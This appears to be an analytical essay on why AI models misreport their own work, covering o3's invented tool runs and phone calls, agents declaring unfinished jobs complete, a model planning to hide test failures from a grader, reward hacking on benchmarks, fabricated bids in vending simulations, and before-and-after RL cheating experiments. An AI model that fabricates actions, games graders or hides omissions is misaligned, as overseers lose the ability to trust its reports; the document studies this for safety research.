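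Training with tools is a poor explanation for some of the false claims that users saw after o3's release. Mowshowitz's post *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025) collects their complaints. When one user was looking for a place to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café, and it had invented the details. When another asked about the chances of moving up from the waiting list for a Fulbright grant, o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions as sources. OpenAI may well have trained o3 with a Python tool, but it seems very unlikely that any training environment let o3 attend meetings.

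o3's claims about SymPy and the phone calls are therefore different kinds of evidence. A false claim to have run Python could be left over from training with a real tool, but claiming to have spoken to someone suggests that o3 was imitating a person or had learned to make its answers look well researched by any means.

### Reasoning that the model can no longer read

The third explanation is that o3 no longer has access to its earlier reasoning when it answers a follow-up question. The software removes its chain of thought after each reply, leaving only the visible conversation. If a user asks how it found a large prime number, o3 has to produce a plausible account, which for such a number involves a computer program.

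The removal of o3's earlier reasoning could explain its invented stories without anything unusual in training. OpenAI documents this removal for developers who build on its models, and it is a known part of the product's design that affects every conversation. An observer who attributes the stories to a faulty grader could be mistaking an effect of the product's design for an effect of training.

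Missing reasoning best explains why o3 persisted. By the time the tester pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the conversation contained several messages in which o3 had apparently run code, and nothing that contradicted them. Inventing a clipboard error kept the story consistent. But even without its earlier reasoning, an honest model could have answered that it had no record of running anything and no tool to run it with.

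The removal of earlier reasoning also can't explain a false claim in a first reply, because there is no earlier reasoning yet. OpenAI later asked o3 questions about charts after removing the images, and graded 87% of its responses as deceptive. If each question was asked separately, as is normal in such benchmarks, o3 had its full reasoning available and still described charts it hadn't been given.

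Transluce proposed a test that runs the same conversations with and without the earlier reasoning and compares how often the model makes false claims. If o3 correctly reports that it ran no code once the reasoning is restored, the product design caused much of the problem. If o3 still claims it ran code when it can see its own reasoning to the contrary, training is the more likely cause. OpenAI is best placed to run this test on o3 because it has the hidden reasoning.

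It would help to count false statements in first replies separately from those in follow-ups. Restoring the model's reasoning could sharply reduce the elaborate excuses in follow-ups while leaving the original false claims untouched. In a single combined rate, the design would then appear to explain about half of all the false statements, when it explained most of the excuses and none of the original claims.

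### Confused or rewarded

Mowshowitz's post led to an argument on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, about whether o3 was confused or had learned to deceive. Mowshowitz had already quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who blamed "softer verification functions", meaning graders that judge qualities harder to check than whether code passes a test. A model applying a rubric is one such grader, and it can't check whether a calculation cited in an answer took place unless it also sees a record of the tool calls.

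One commenter thought that many of the false claims were improvisation. o3 had told this user that it spent a weekend reading documents, when the work had taken 36 seconds. Nobody would believe the claim, and o3 would gain nothing if someone did, since users prefer a fast answer. But a person given the same task might truthfully say it. On this view, o3 was filling in the details of a human-like character, as a language model does before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Another commenter added that the assistant is itself a character the model has learned to write. People built that character largely out of human behaviour, so it will make claims like the one about the weekend unless training specifically prevents it.

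A commenter argued instead that o3 was behaving exactly like a model that had successfully exploited model-graded rubrics during outcome-based reinforcement learning. In METR's tests, o3 had openly described some of its exploits as cheating, so confusion would be a strange explanation for its conduct there. The commenter saw no reason to explain the conversations differently.

The main disagreement is over whether a pointless lie is evidence against reward as the cause. Lying gains o3 nothing from the user, which suggests that it is. But a habit that earned reward in training can persist where it earns nothing, and a rubric grader might have rewarded signs of effort that a user finds absurd. A claim to have spent a weekend reading would then be a shortcut used out of place, like o3's search for answer files that did not exist. However, people often write about spending weekends reading, so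 a model trained without any such reward might make the same claim nearly as often. The claim is therefore only weak evidence that reward was the cause.

The commenter who defended the "confused" view also suspected that training was to blame, because OpenAI had greatly increased reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks and this had disrupted the gentler training that teaches a model to be a helpful and honest assistant. Both sides would then expect more false claims from the o-series than from the GPT series, so Transluce's comparison of the two series can't show which side is right.

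The two explanations predict different patterns in where the claims appear. If rubrics rewarded o3 for seeming thorough, its inventions should mostly involve checking, sources and measurements, and should be rarer where they wouldn't make an answer seem better. A confused model should invent details of a human life fairly evenly across contexts, including small talk. The explanations also predict different responses to a plain reminder that the assistant is a language model with no code tool. Inventions caused by confusion should mostly disappear, while a rewarded habit should partly survive. This second test is less reliable because a clear instruction can suppress a rewarded habit too, as "Please don't cheat" did in the chess scenario.

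The chain of thought could distinguish them better. A confused model should reason as though the tool existed, while the reasoning of a model that has learned to satisfy graders might include a plan to hide that it can't do the task. Mowshowitz's post quotes a user who gave o3 a hard puzzle and reported that its displayed thinking included a proposal to make up an answer to satisfy the user.

In a fuller example that OpenAI published from the joint exercise, o3 had to sort a million integers in under a millisecond and write tests showing that it had done so. In its reasoning, o3 described the requirement as unrealistic and considered customising the tests so that they would pass. It then deceptively claimed to have completed the task. In another impossible task, which required a password check faster than the security settings allowed, o3 instead reasoned that the task might be a trick and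 that it must not cheat. OpenAI described the deceptive examples as highly atypical and found them in scenarios designed to stress models.

OpenAI has also looked for deception in more ordinary use, defining it as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. It used a monitor to check the reasoning behind a large sample of responses from conversations representative of real traffic, and the monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, about a fifth of the monitor's flags were mistaken, and it missed about a sixth of the real cases. Some flags also concerned minor matters. Even so, a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its response to the user is hard to explain by role-play alone.

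The GPT-5 card comes close to endorsing the reward explanation. It says that models may learn in reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It then gives o3's false claims about its actions as an example of deception, citing Transluce. OpenAI does not attribute those claims to a specific grader, and it says that models may learn some deception from the text they are trained on before reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI study found that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as its reinforcement learning went on.

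Each explanation probably fits some of o3's false claims. Reward is the better explanation when o3 invents a check or a source that makes an answer look reliable, especially when its reasoning contradicts what it tells the user. Improvisation is enough to explain the claim about a weekend of reading, and either could explain the one about the MacBook. These cases support the broad claim that some of OpenAI's graders accepted answers they could not verify, but they don't identify the graders or show what their rubrics rewarded.

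### False claims in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that the model could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the web browser, made it return errors, or removed an image the user was asking about. OpenAI chose these settings because earlier reasoning models had been markedly deceptive in them. o3's training therefore seems to have either lacked such tasks or not rewarded honesty on them strongly enough.

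OpenAI then compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 system:

| Share of responses graded or flagged as deceptive | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Chart questions with the image removed | 87% | 9% |
| Sample representative of real traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The rate fell by about four-fifths on the broken-tools test, which is the closest to Transluce's study, and by a little over half in representative traffic. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same kinds of failure that the first three tests measure, so the smaller fall in traffic is probably the better guide to how far the honesty spread beyond that training. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share that the model correctly recognised rose only from 44% to 53%.

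*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, also found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3 in Apollo's scenarios, though it still did so, for instance by submitting falsified measurements to auditors.

The improvement shows that training can reduce false claims a good deal, but it doesn't show that training caused them. Rewarding a model for admitting failure should help whether the model had been confused or had been exploiting graders.

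The cause is known for a related behaviour in GPT-5.1, which used its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. In a passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, OpenAI traced this to a bug that accidentally rewarded superficial use of the web tool during training. The behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deception at release. GPT-5.1 did call a tool but misled users about its purpose, whereas o3 claimed to have used tools that it never called.

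Adding two numbers doesn't require a web browser, and human text contains few examples of people doing sums in one and presenting this as research. An outsider who noticed a model doing this would have had good reason to suspect that training had rewarded opening the browser. The laptop claims are much weaker evidence of what training rewarded, because imitation of ordinary human writing easily explains them.

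OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still lists using a calculator tool to avoid citations as a deceptive behaviour, alongside the categories from the GPT-5 card. OpenAI estimates how often these behaviours occur in representative traffic, mainly to catch large changes for the worse before a release.

By September 2026, OpenAI's headline figure covered far more than invented tool results, so it can't be used to extend the comparison between o3 and GPT-5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought may therefore miss more of Astra's false claims than it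 missed of o3's, so fewer flags would not necessarily mean a more honest model.

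## Unfinished and overstated work in later agents

The problem with later agents was often that they skipped part of a large job and reported the whole job as finished, on tasks where no test suite could reveal the omission. Skipped work is harder for an observer to point to than a replaced scoring function or an invented SymPy output.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes such behaviour at length. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety organisation's chief scientist, based it mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Many of his tasks were very large, and the agents often ran unattended for long periods while a planning agent divided and assigned the work.

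In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert code to asynchronous operation, which lets a program pause one task and work on another. Under the plan, the new code would be interruptible at certain points and have tests. Opus 4.5 wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, Opus 4.5 called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

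Plain admissions like this were typical. An agent setting up new machines ran a script that failed but reported the task as done. When Greenblatt asked, it turned out to have known about the failure. Another agent had to merge several competing solutions, one of which was blatantly cheating to raise its score. The agent didn't flag the cheating until he asked, and by then he had wasted time tuning the merged version. o3, by contrast, had kept defending its story about SymPy when questioned.

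Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, but some agents came close. He added a check that stopped agents from exiting until they printed a statement that they had finished the task and gone through a checklist, and some printed it when it was false.

He calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", in which the model tries to look successful because of a mix of habits that worked in training rather than one coherent goal. He thinks the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

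His experience with AI reviewers makes this plausible. When a second model reviewed the work, a misleading write-up sometimes convinced it that the work was sound, occasionally even when he had told it to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. A developer that used a similar model as a grader would face the same problem, and training would reinforce whatever persuaded the grader. Still, the fact that a reviewer could be fooled in April 2026 doesn't prove that Anthropic's graders were fooled earlier.

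### Stopping early and skipping the hard parts

Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Its window held 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some software gets around this limit by compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary so the model can continue. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may have penalised long attempts in training. Alternatively, the training software may have handled compaction badly, so attempts that ran out of room were cut off and failed.

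These two causes predict different stopping points. A model that stops to avoid being cut off should stop at a certain distance from the limit, wherever the limit is, while a model trained with a length penalty should stop after a certain amount of work. Opus 4.6 offers a rough test, because its window is five times as large as Opus 4.5's. It tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens out of a million, later than Opus 4.5 could have. Stopping that far from the limit counts somewhat against the cut-off explanation, unless Anthropic's training runs had a lower limit than the finished product. It doesn't establish a deliberate length penalty either, since a training formula can favour brevity by accident. The original GRPO formula divides by length, which favours shorter answers among those that pass, but longer ones among those that fail.

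It seems unlikely that the model left work unfinished only because it lost track of the job as its context filled up, with no influence from the rewards. A model that had lost track should skip easy and hard parts alike, and should struggle to list what is missing. Greenblatt found that the agents mostly skipped the trickier parts, and that an agent asked whether it had completed the instructions immediately answered that it hadn't.

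The agents often cited time constraints when there were none. Stopping early gained nothing in Greenblatt's runs but would have increased reward under a length penalty, so it is an out-of-place shortcut like o3's search for missing answer files. The wording of the excuse is weaker evidence about training than the stopping, because people often blame lack of time for unfinished work. A model could have picked the phrase up from human writing, as o3 probably did with its claim about a MacBook.

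Greenblatt guesses that agents skip parts of a job because training rewarded leaving out work that might visibly fail, and not mentioning the omission. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent that attempts the hardest part of a job fails half the time, and the grader always notices. If the agent skips that part, the grader notices only 20% of the time. If a pass scores one point, attempting the part averages 0.5 points and skipping it averages 0.8. A confident summary that makes the omission harder to notice raises the average for skipping further. Attempting the part scores higher on average only if the grader catches more than half of the omissions.

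Another possible explanation is that the model skips what it can't do. In Greenblatt's examples, the difficult parts of a task are usually also the hard ones to check, so the examples don't distinguish the two explanations well. A better test would give an agent a task with two equally difficult parts, only one of which is checked automatically. If the agent lacks the ability, it should do equally badly on both, but if it learned from graders that overlook omissions, it should mostly neglect the unchecked part.

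One of his observations already supports the grading explanation. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, agents often answered that it was a documented limitation or something for the future. The agents were much more likely to do the work when a human user hinted that it should be done. If they lacked the ability, it should make little difference who asked.

### Keeping away from tests

Greenblatt also reported, with less confidence, that the agents avoided checks that might expose flaws in their work. They wrote narrow unit tests that were almost sure to pass, and rarely ran the whole program as a user would, even when he explicitly asked them to. He guesses that failing tests coincided with low reward in training, so the model learned to avoid seeing them while still appearing to test thoroughly.

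He also thinks that the models may just be poor at this kind of testing. One could check by asking the same model to test a program that another team wrote. A model that lacks the skill will test that program badly too. If the model runs demanding end-to-end tests on other people's code but avoids them on its own, reward is the better explanation. It would also be worth repeating the comparison after telling the model that a failed test won't count against it, though a habit strongly reinforced in training might persist anyway.

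The asynchronous conversion suggests another effect of training. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to remove the old functions, it did so only partly, perhaps because the existing tests still used them, and it didn't say that the job was incomplete. He suggests that Anthropic had penalised edits to existing tests as reward hacking, which would have made the model reluctant to change tests even when the job required it. Anthropic would have had good reason to do this, since changing the tests was by far the most common way Claude models cheated on *ImpossibleBench*.

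If he is right, the behaviour comes from a measure against cheating, not from a flaw in a grader. But Opus 4.5 may only have been cautious about changing someone else's files, as many programmers are. That caution should make it equally reluctant to edit configuration files and documentation, while a penalty on test edits should make it reluctant to edit only tests. Greenblatt also suggests that Opus 4.5 may have avoided switching the tests to the new functions because this would have made it more obvious that the functions didn't work. To rule that out, the comparison between file types should include cases where the new code works.

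The guess that graders missed omissions is the best supported of the four, because the agents could say what they had skipped and responded differently to different audiences. The guess that training penalized test edits rests largely on one anecdote.

### Misaligned or not good enough

Greenblatt says he is guessing at motives and "doing some psychologizing". He also warns that his use of the models is unusual, because he leaves them to work alone on tasks that are very hard or hard to check, often outside ordinary software engineering. People who work closely with an agent on typical programming tasks should see these problems much less. On a few kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, but he doesn't know how far that figure applies to other tasks.

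It is also hard to tell whether a model isn't trying or isn't able. In one project, an agent built a set of questions that were each meant to require several steps of reasoning, but it included the answer to an intermediate step in the question. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed a neatly formatted sample and raised no concern. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the flaw. Greenblatt thinks the agent may have been protecting the appearance of its work, or may not have looked for a problem until he asked.

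His comparison of the two models is also uncertain. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 but cheated more brazenly. He attributes the more complete work mainly to Opus 4.6's larger context window. The cheating may have been more brazen because he moved to harder tasks around the time Opus 4.6 came out.

People told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less than Anthropic's models did but was also less competent on loosely specified tasks. He suspects that Anthropic trained its models relatively more on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make them better at such tasks and also teach them to impress graders. His explanation rests on second-hand impressions of products that differ in many other ways.

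Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 in February 2026 as "a well-aligned model". Greenblatt's account and Anthropic's could both be accurate, because they cover different work. He thinks the gap comes partly from this difference in usage and partly from Anthropic's reliance on its own measures. He leaves open whether commercial incentives explain the rest.

### The forecasts so far

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, these problems would shrink greatly or at least stop being among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks as difficult for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He expected similar behaviour to persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

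Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, reports large improvements. In a test of how honestly models report on their own coding work, Opus 4.8 was dishonest about five times less often than Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and nearly 17 times less often than Sonnet 4.6. In a separate test, it was the first Anthropic model that never misreported flawed results. Overconfidence fell tenfold compared with Opus 4.7.

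Early stopping seems to have improved less than overselling so far, although Greenblatt had been more confident of progress on early stopping. People who tried Opus 4.8 before release complained that it hesitated, stopped too soon, and sometimes told users to go to bed. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the card with the company's internal discussions. The resulting review mentions a prominent pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation, and some evidence from the model's internal activity that it was aware of taking a shortcut.

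One rare incident closely resembles his trouble with the exit check. A grader model was supposed to keep Opus 4.8 working until its tests passed, but it received only the last 400 kilobytes of the record. Opus 4.8 read the script behind the check and concluded that the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and planned to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of those 400 kilobytes.

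Anthropic was most concerned that Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated during training about how graders would assess it. The company wrote that this may suggest the model "prioritizes the appearance of task success over actual task success", which is nearly Greenblatt's description. Anthropic found no matching increase in bad behaviour, but agreed with the review that it would ideally have better measurements of whether the model games its training.

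The improvements are evidence for Greenblatt's 70% forecast, at least for coding. They don't settle it, because a fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve, and his forecast is about tasks at the edge of what a model can do. He had raised the same objection to Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview, which, much like earlier models, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to cheat.

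Some evidence on harder-to-check work comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In August 2026, Greenblatt and two METR researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse a very large set of agent records. They report that its analyses were often unreliable, ran to more than a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They did not catch it lying, though they weren't confident that they would have. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that hard-to-check work would improve more slowly, but he was one of the people judging the work, and the poor analysis could again be due to a lack of ability.

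### Training on tasks that models usually fail

In July 2026, the writer 1a3orn tried to explain in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* why reward hacking persisted even though every developer knew that leaky graders cause it. 1a3orn infers that models spend most of their reinforcement learning on tasks they usually fail. Research on training suggests that a model learns most from tasks it will probably fail on one try but pass at least once in 64, and Epoch AI's interviews indicate that developers look for such tasks. For example, a model that passes a task 1.5% of the time has about a 62% chance of passing it at least once in 64 tries.

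If this is right, even a shortcut that rarely succeeds can matter a great deal on hard tasks. Suppose a shortcut passes in 3% of attempts. If the model solves a task honestly 60% of the time, honest solutions receive 20 times as much total reinforcement as the shortcut, but if it solves the task honestly only 1.5% of the time, the shortcut receives twice as much as honest solutions. A developer could therefore fix most of the flaws in its graders and still teach the model to cheat on its hardest tasks.

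The essay proposes a different mechanism, which could operate even with perfect graders. It cites Anthropic research on an internal state that functions like desperation. This state appears when a model's tests keep failing, and it makes cheating more likely. On very hard tasks, a model may enter this state even during an honest attempt that succeeds. Rewarding the attempt would then strengthen the state along with everything else that led to the answer.

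1a3orn also suggests that training often gives a model no reason to report that it is stuck, because the user is often missing. On a real job, the model can tell the user. In a training environment with no simulated user, or a careless one, that report earns no reward, so the model learns to keep trying anything that might pass. Some environments do reward a model for admitting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5. But if it always becomes clear quickly that those tasks are impossible, the model may learn to admit defeat only on short tasks. The essay acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that simulated users are often sloppy or inconsistent with one another.

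The prediction that agents never give up seems to conflict with Greenblatt's account of agents that stop too soon. The two are compatible if training doesn't reward agents for admitting failure, whether a program or a lenient reader checks their work. If a program checks the result, a stuck agent can gain only by pressing on, perhaps by cheating, but with a lenient reader it can also gain by declaring success. One could test this by giving agents the same impossible task with and without an automatic check, and varying how long they must work before discovering that it is impossible.

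The claim about task difficulty comes mostly from published research and interviews, not from how released models behave. Desperate-looking behaviour is consistent with the claim, but it would be equally consistent with other kinds of training, including training on broken tasks. Even carefully made tasks are often faulty. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. A model trained on problems with these errors would usually fail them too, however capable it was.

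In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation that included many impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal answer keys. They drew no conclusion about how training had produced the behaviour, because that was outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI withheld some details of the main model's training. The agents' interest in the scoring is consistent with training on graders that could be exploited, but an agent given an impossible task also has an immediate reason to study the scoring.

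METR regards the training cause as an open question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers trace serious misbehaviour to particular training runs. They would need to run the models, search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, test the effect of removing parts of that data.

### Ruthlessness in business simulations

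Vending-Bench, a simulation from the evaluation company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a vending-machine business for a year. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Opus 4.6 beat its rivals while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were also deceptive, that Opus 4.8 was an improvement, and that the newer Claude Fable 5 moved back toward the earlier models' behaviour. Andon Labs argues that models want to behave badly if their training environments reward it, and then rationalise what they do.

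The simulation itself provides a simpler explanation, because its instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. The model may also reason that it isn't cheating anyone real. Removing the phrase "whatever it takes" and asking the model to run the business honestly would help to show whether the behaviour comes from the simulation or from training. If the model still fabricates quotes and refuses refunds, it probably learned to do so in training.

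Anthropic's disclosures give unusually direct, though partial, support for the training explanation. Part of Opus 4.7's training covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this part had contributed to misbehaviour and left it out when training Opus 4.8. It reports that Opus 4.8 took far fewer misaligned actions on its own initiative than Opus 4.7.

The disclosure doesn't confirm that the business simulations rewarded ruthlessness itself. The component also covered adversarial agents, and a model could learn to distrust and exploit others by practicing against them. Anthropic's finding is about Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 was already avoiding refunds. Outsiders also didn't predict the disclosure in this case, because Andon Labs published its argument about training environments twelve days after the Opus 4.8 card came out.

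Removing the component may have changed Opus 4.8's behavior more than its reasons for it. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model declining to fix prices because this was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 also reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain. It seems to have been weighing penalties more than objecting to the conduct, so it might behave worse wherever it expects no penalty.

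The improvement did not last in later models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that called for refunds. The vending results alone can't show whether Anthropic had restored the business training. If it had, the results would support the idea that such training was responsible. If it had not, other training, or the instruction to do whatever it takes, was enough to produce the same conduct.

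## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning raises the rate of cheating

A model's cheating is evidence about its training only if training affects how much models cheat. If models cheated just as often without reinforcement learning, we could learn nothing about OpenAI's graders from o3's tampering with the clock. The most direct check is to give a model the same opportunities to cheat before and after reinforcement learning. The two versions share an architecture and most of their training data, so any difference in cheating probably comes from the training in between.

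Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in many other ways. They can also respond differently to the same change of prompt. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip or abandon an impossible task, models from OpenAI and xAI cheated much less, while the others cheated about as often as before or slightly more.

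OpenAI has not released a version of o3 from before its reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore compare rates of cheating before and after reinforcement learning in open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Eight settings and four pairs of models

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users or developers would not want. They classify three of them as coding settings.

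| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant itself |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording invalid sales |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that would earn a high reward |
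| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Easy contest problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Hard contest problems | The same, with harder problems |

In the customer service and email settings, the score is the difference between two conditions. An assistant that leaves out the rating link for every customer scores zero, because leaving it out suggests that the rating influences its behavior only if it treats angry customers differently.

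The four pairs were DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. In every pair, the second model gamed its instructions or scoring more often than the first, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Averaged across models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

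A relative rise of 301% means the rate roughly quadrupled, which could still be a small change in absolute terms. For example, a hypothetical rise from 5% to 20% of attempts is a 300% increase, while a rise from 35% to 50% is a 43% increase, though both add 15 percentage points. Part of the contrast between coding and the other settings could therefore come from lower starting rates in coding.

The OLMo pair is the weakest test. Its "before" model had already been trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and R1, so it could have learned to cheat by imitating them before any reinforcement learning. Its developers then combined reinforcement learning with training on preferred answers, and either could have caused the rise. This pair had the smallest increase, 32%, as one would expect if the first model had already learned to cheat to some extent. The next smallest was DeepSeek's, at 56%.

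### Cheating takes skill

Reinforcement learning also makes models more competent, and therefore better able to cheat. The earlier models often made too little progress on the data entry task to have a chance to cheat. In the contest settings, a model counts as gaming only if it passes all the tests, both the correct ones and the wrong one, within three attempts, so a model that can't solve the problem will usually fail and appear honest.

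All three coding settings have this weakness, so the 301% probably overstates how much more willing the models became. The 43% is a safer guide to willingness, because picking an answer that the prompt marks as high-scoring takes almost no skill. The later models also wrote more often about features of the task that made cheating possible, such as a check that would accept a summary of a missing article. They may have thought more about scoring or only written down more of what they thought.

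Even taken at face value, the increases only help an observer infer that a model went through reinforcement learning, which is rarely in doubt. If reinforcement learning raises the cheating rate by 56%, a single instance of cheating is 1.56 times as likely from a model trained with it as from one trained without it. An observer who started at even odds would then be 61% confident that the model had this training. If the increase were 301%, the observer would be 80% confident.

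### Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the bottom

The same study tested finished commercial models, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed least. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is surprising, because it was notorious for special-casing and had cheated on 70% of the altered software tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. It still cheated sometimes in this study. In one data entry run, it read the scoring script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

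The two findings are compatible if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned a particular habit rather than a general tendency to chase scores. Its special-casing mostly followed repeated test failures, so the eight settings gave this habit less opportunity to appear. Five of them involve no code, and the contest settings allow three attempts, against up to ten in *ImpossibleBench*. Both Claude models also gamed at least as much with reasoning off as with it on, which fits a habit because they don't seem to have needed to work out a plan.

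A model's reputation for cheating also depends on what people use it for. Many programmers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could notice a hardcoded test. If the model had also tended to hide emails about rival assistants, hardly anyone would have found out. Its reputation is good evidence that special-casing had earned reward, but weak support for the claim that Anthropic's graders were worse than other companies'. A low average over eight settings doesn't show that the graders were sound either, since Anthropic has said that some of its training went wrong.

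### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs that all have honest solutions. The agents had to build a data pipeline, trace a fault through logs, speed up a program or rebuild a damaged dataset. Automatic rules flagged a run if, for example, the agent read answer data that the task had not mentioned, edited the scoring code or forged an intermediate file. Checking by hand, Thaman found that the rules had made three mistakes in 50 flagged runs and missed no cheating in 50 unflagged ones.

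The main comparison is between V3 and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained from the same base model. V3 cheated in 0.6% of scored attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, are far apart. R1-Zero also cheated more in each of the four kinds of job:

| Kind of job | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% |
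| Performance optimisation | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Dataset reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% |

V3's rates for individual kinds of job are less reliable than its overall rate. The stated sample sizes imply roughly 70 scored attempts per kind for each model, so a single case of cheating would produce a rate of about 1.4%.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because V3 and R1-Zero differ in everything DeepSeek-AI did after training the base model. V3 learned from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may cheat because reinforcement learning taught it to, or because it never had the training that teaches an assistant to hold back. R1 received both kinds of training, and its cheating rate in the eight settings was only 56% above V3's. The tests differ too much to compare their results directly, but R1's result is what one would expect if other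 training suppresses some of the cheating.

The size of the gap also depends on difficulty, so there is no single figure for how much reinforcement learning raises cheating, even for one pair of models. On harder versions of the same tasks, V3 cheated 3.9% of the time and R1-Zero 22.3%. The ratio of the two rates fell from about 23 to under 6, while the difference grew from 13 to 18 percentage points.

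Thaman made the environment harder to exploit by moving the grader out of the agent's reach, removing stray files, randomising intermediate outputs and checking each step. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These are averages over all the models, so they don't show how much of the DeepSeek gap would remain. Hardening removed opportunities to cheat without changing the models' weights. During training, the same measures could also change the model, because an exploit that never succeeds never earns reward.

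Thaman also found that within each company, the model trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more. OpenAI's GPT-4o cheated 0.9% of the time and o3 11.8%. The Anthropic example is less convincing. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as the model with more emphasis on reinforcement learning and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0%) as the one with less. If Anthropic did at least as much reinforcement learning on the later model, this pair counts against the pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 0% on the standard jobs, although Greenblatt repeatedly caught it presenting unfinished work as complete. Thaman's rules detect forged files and altered checks, so they would miss a misleading summary.

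### Changing only the grader

The before-and-after comparisons don't show that exploitable graders caused the rise, because the researchers did not know how many of the graders were exploitable. Testing whether they caused it requires training the same model twice and changing only the grader.

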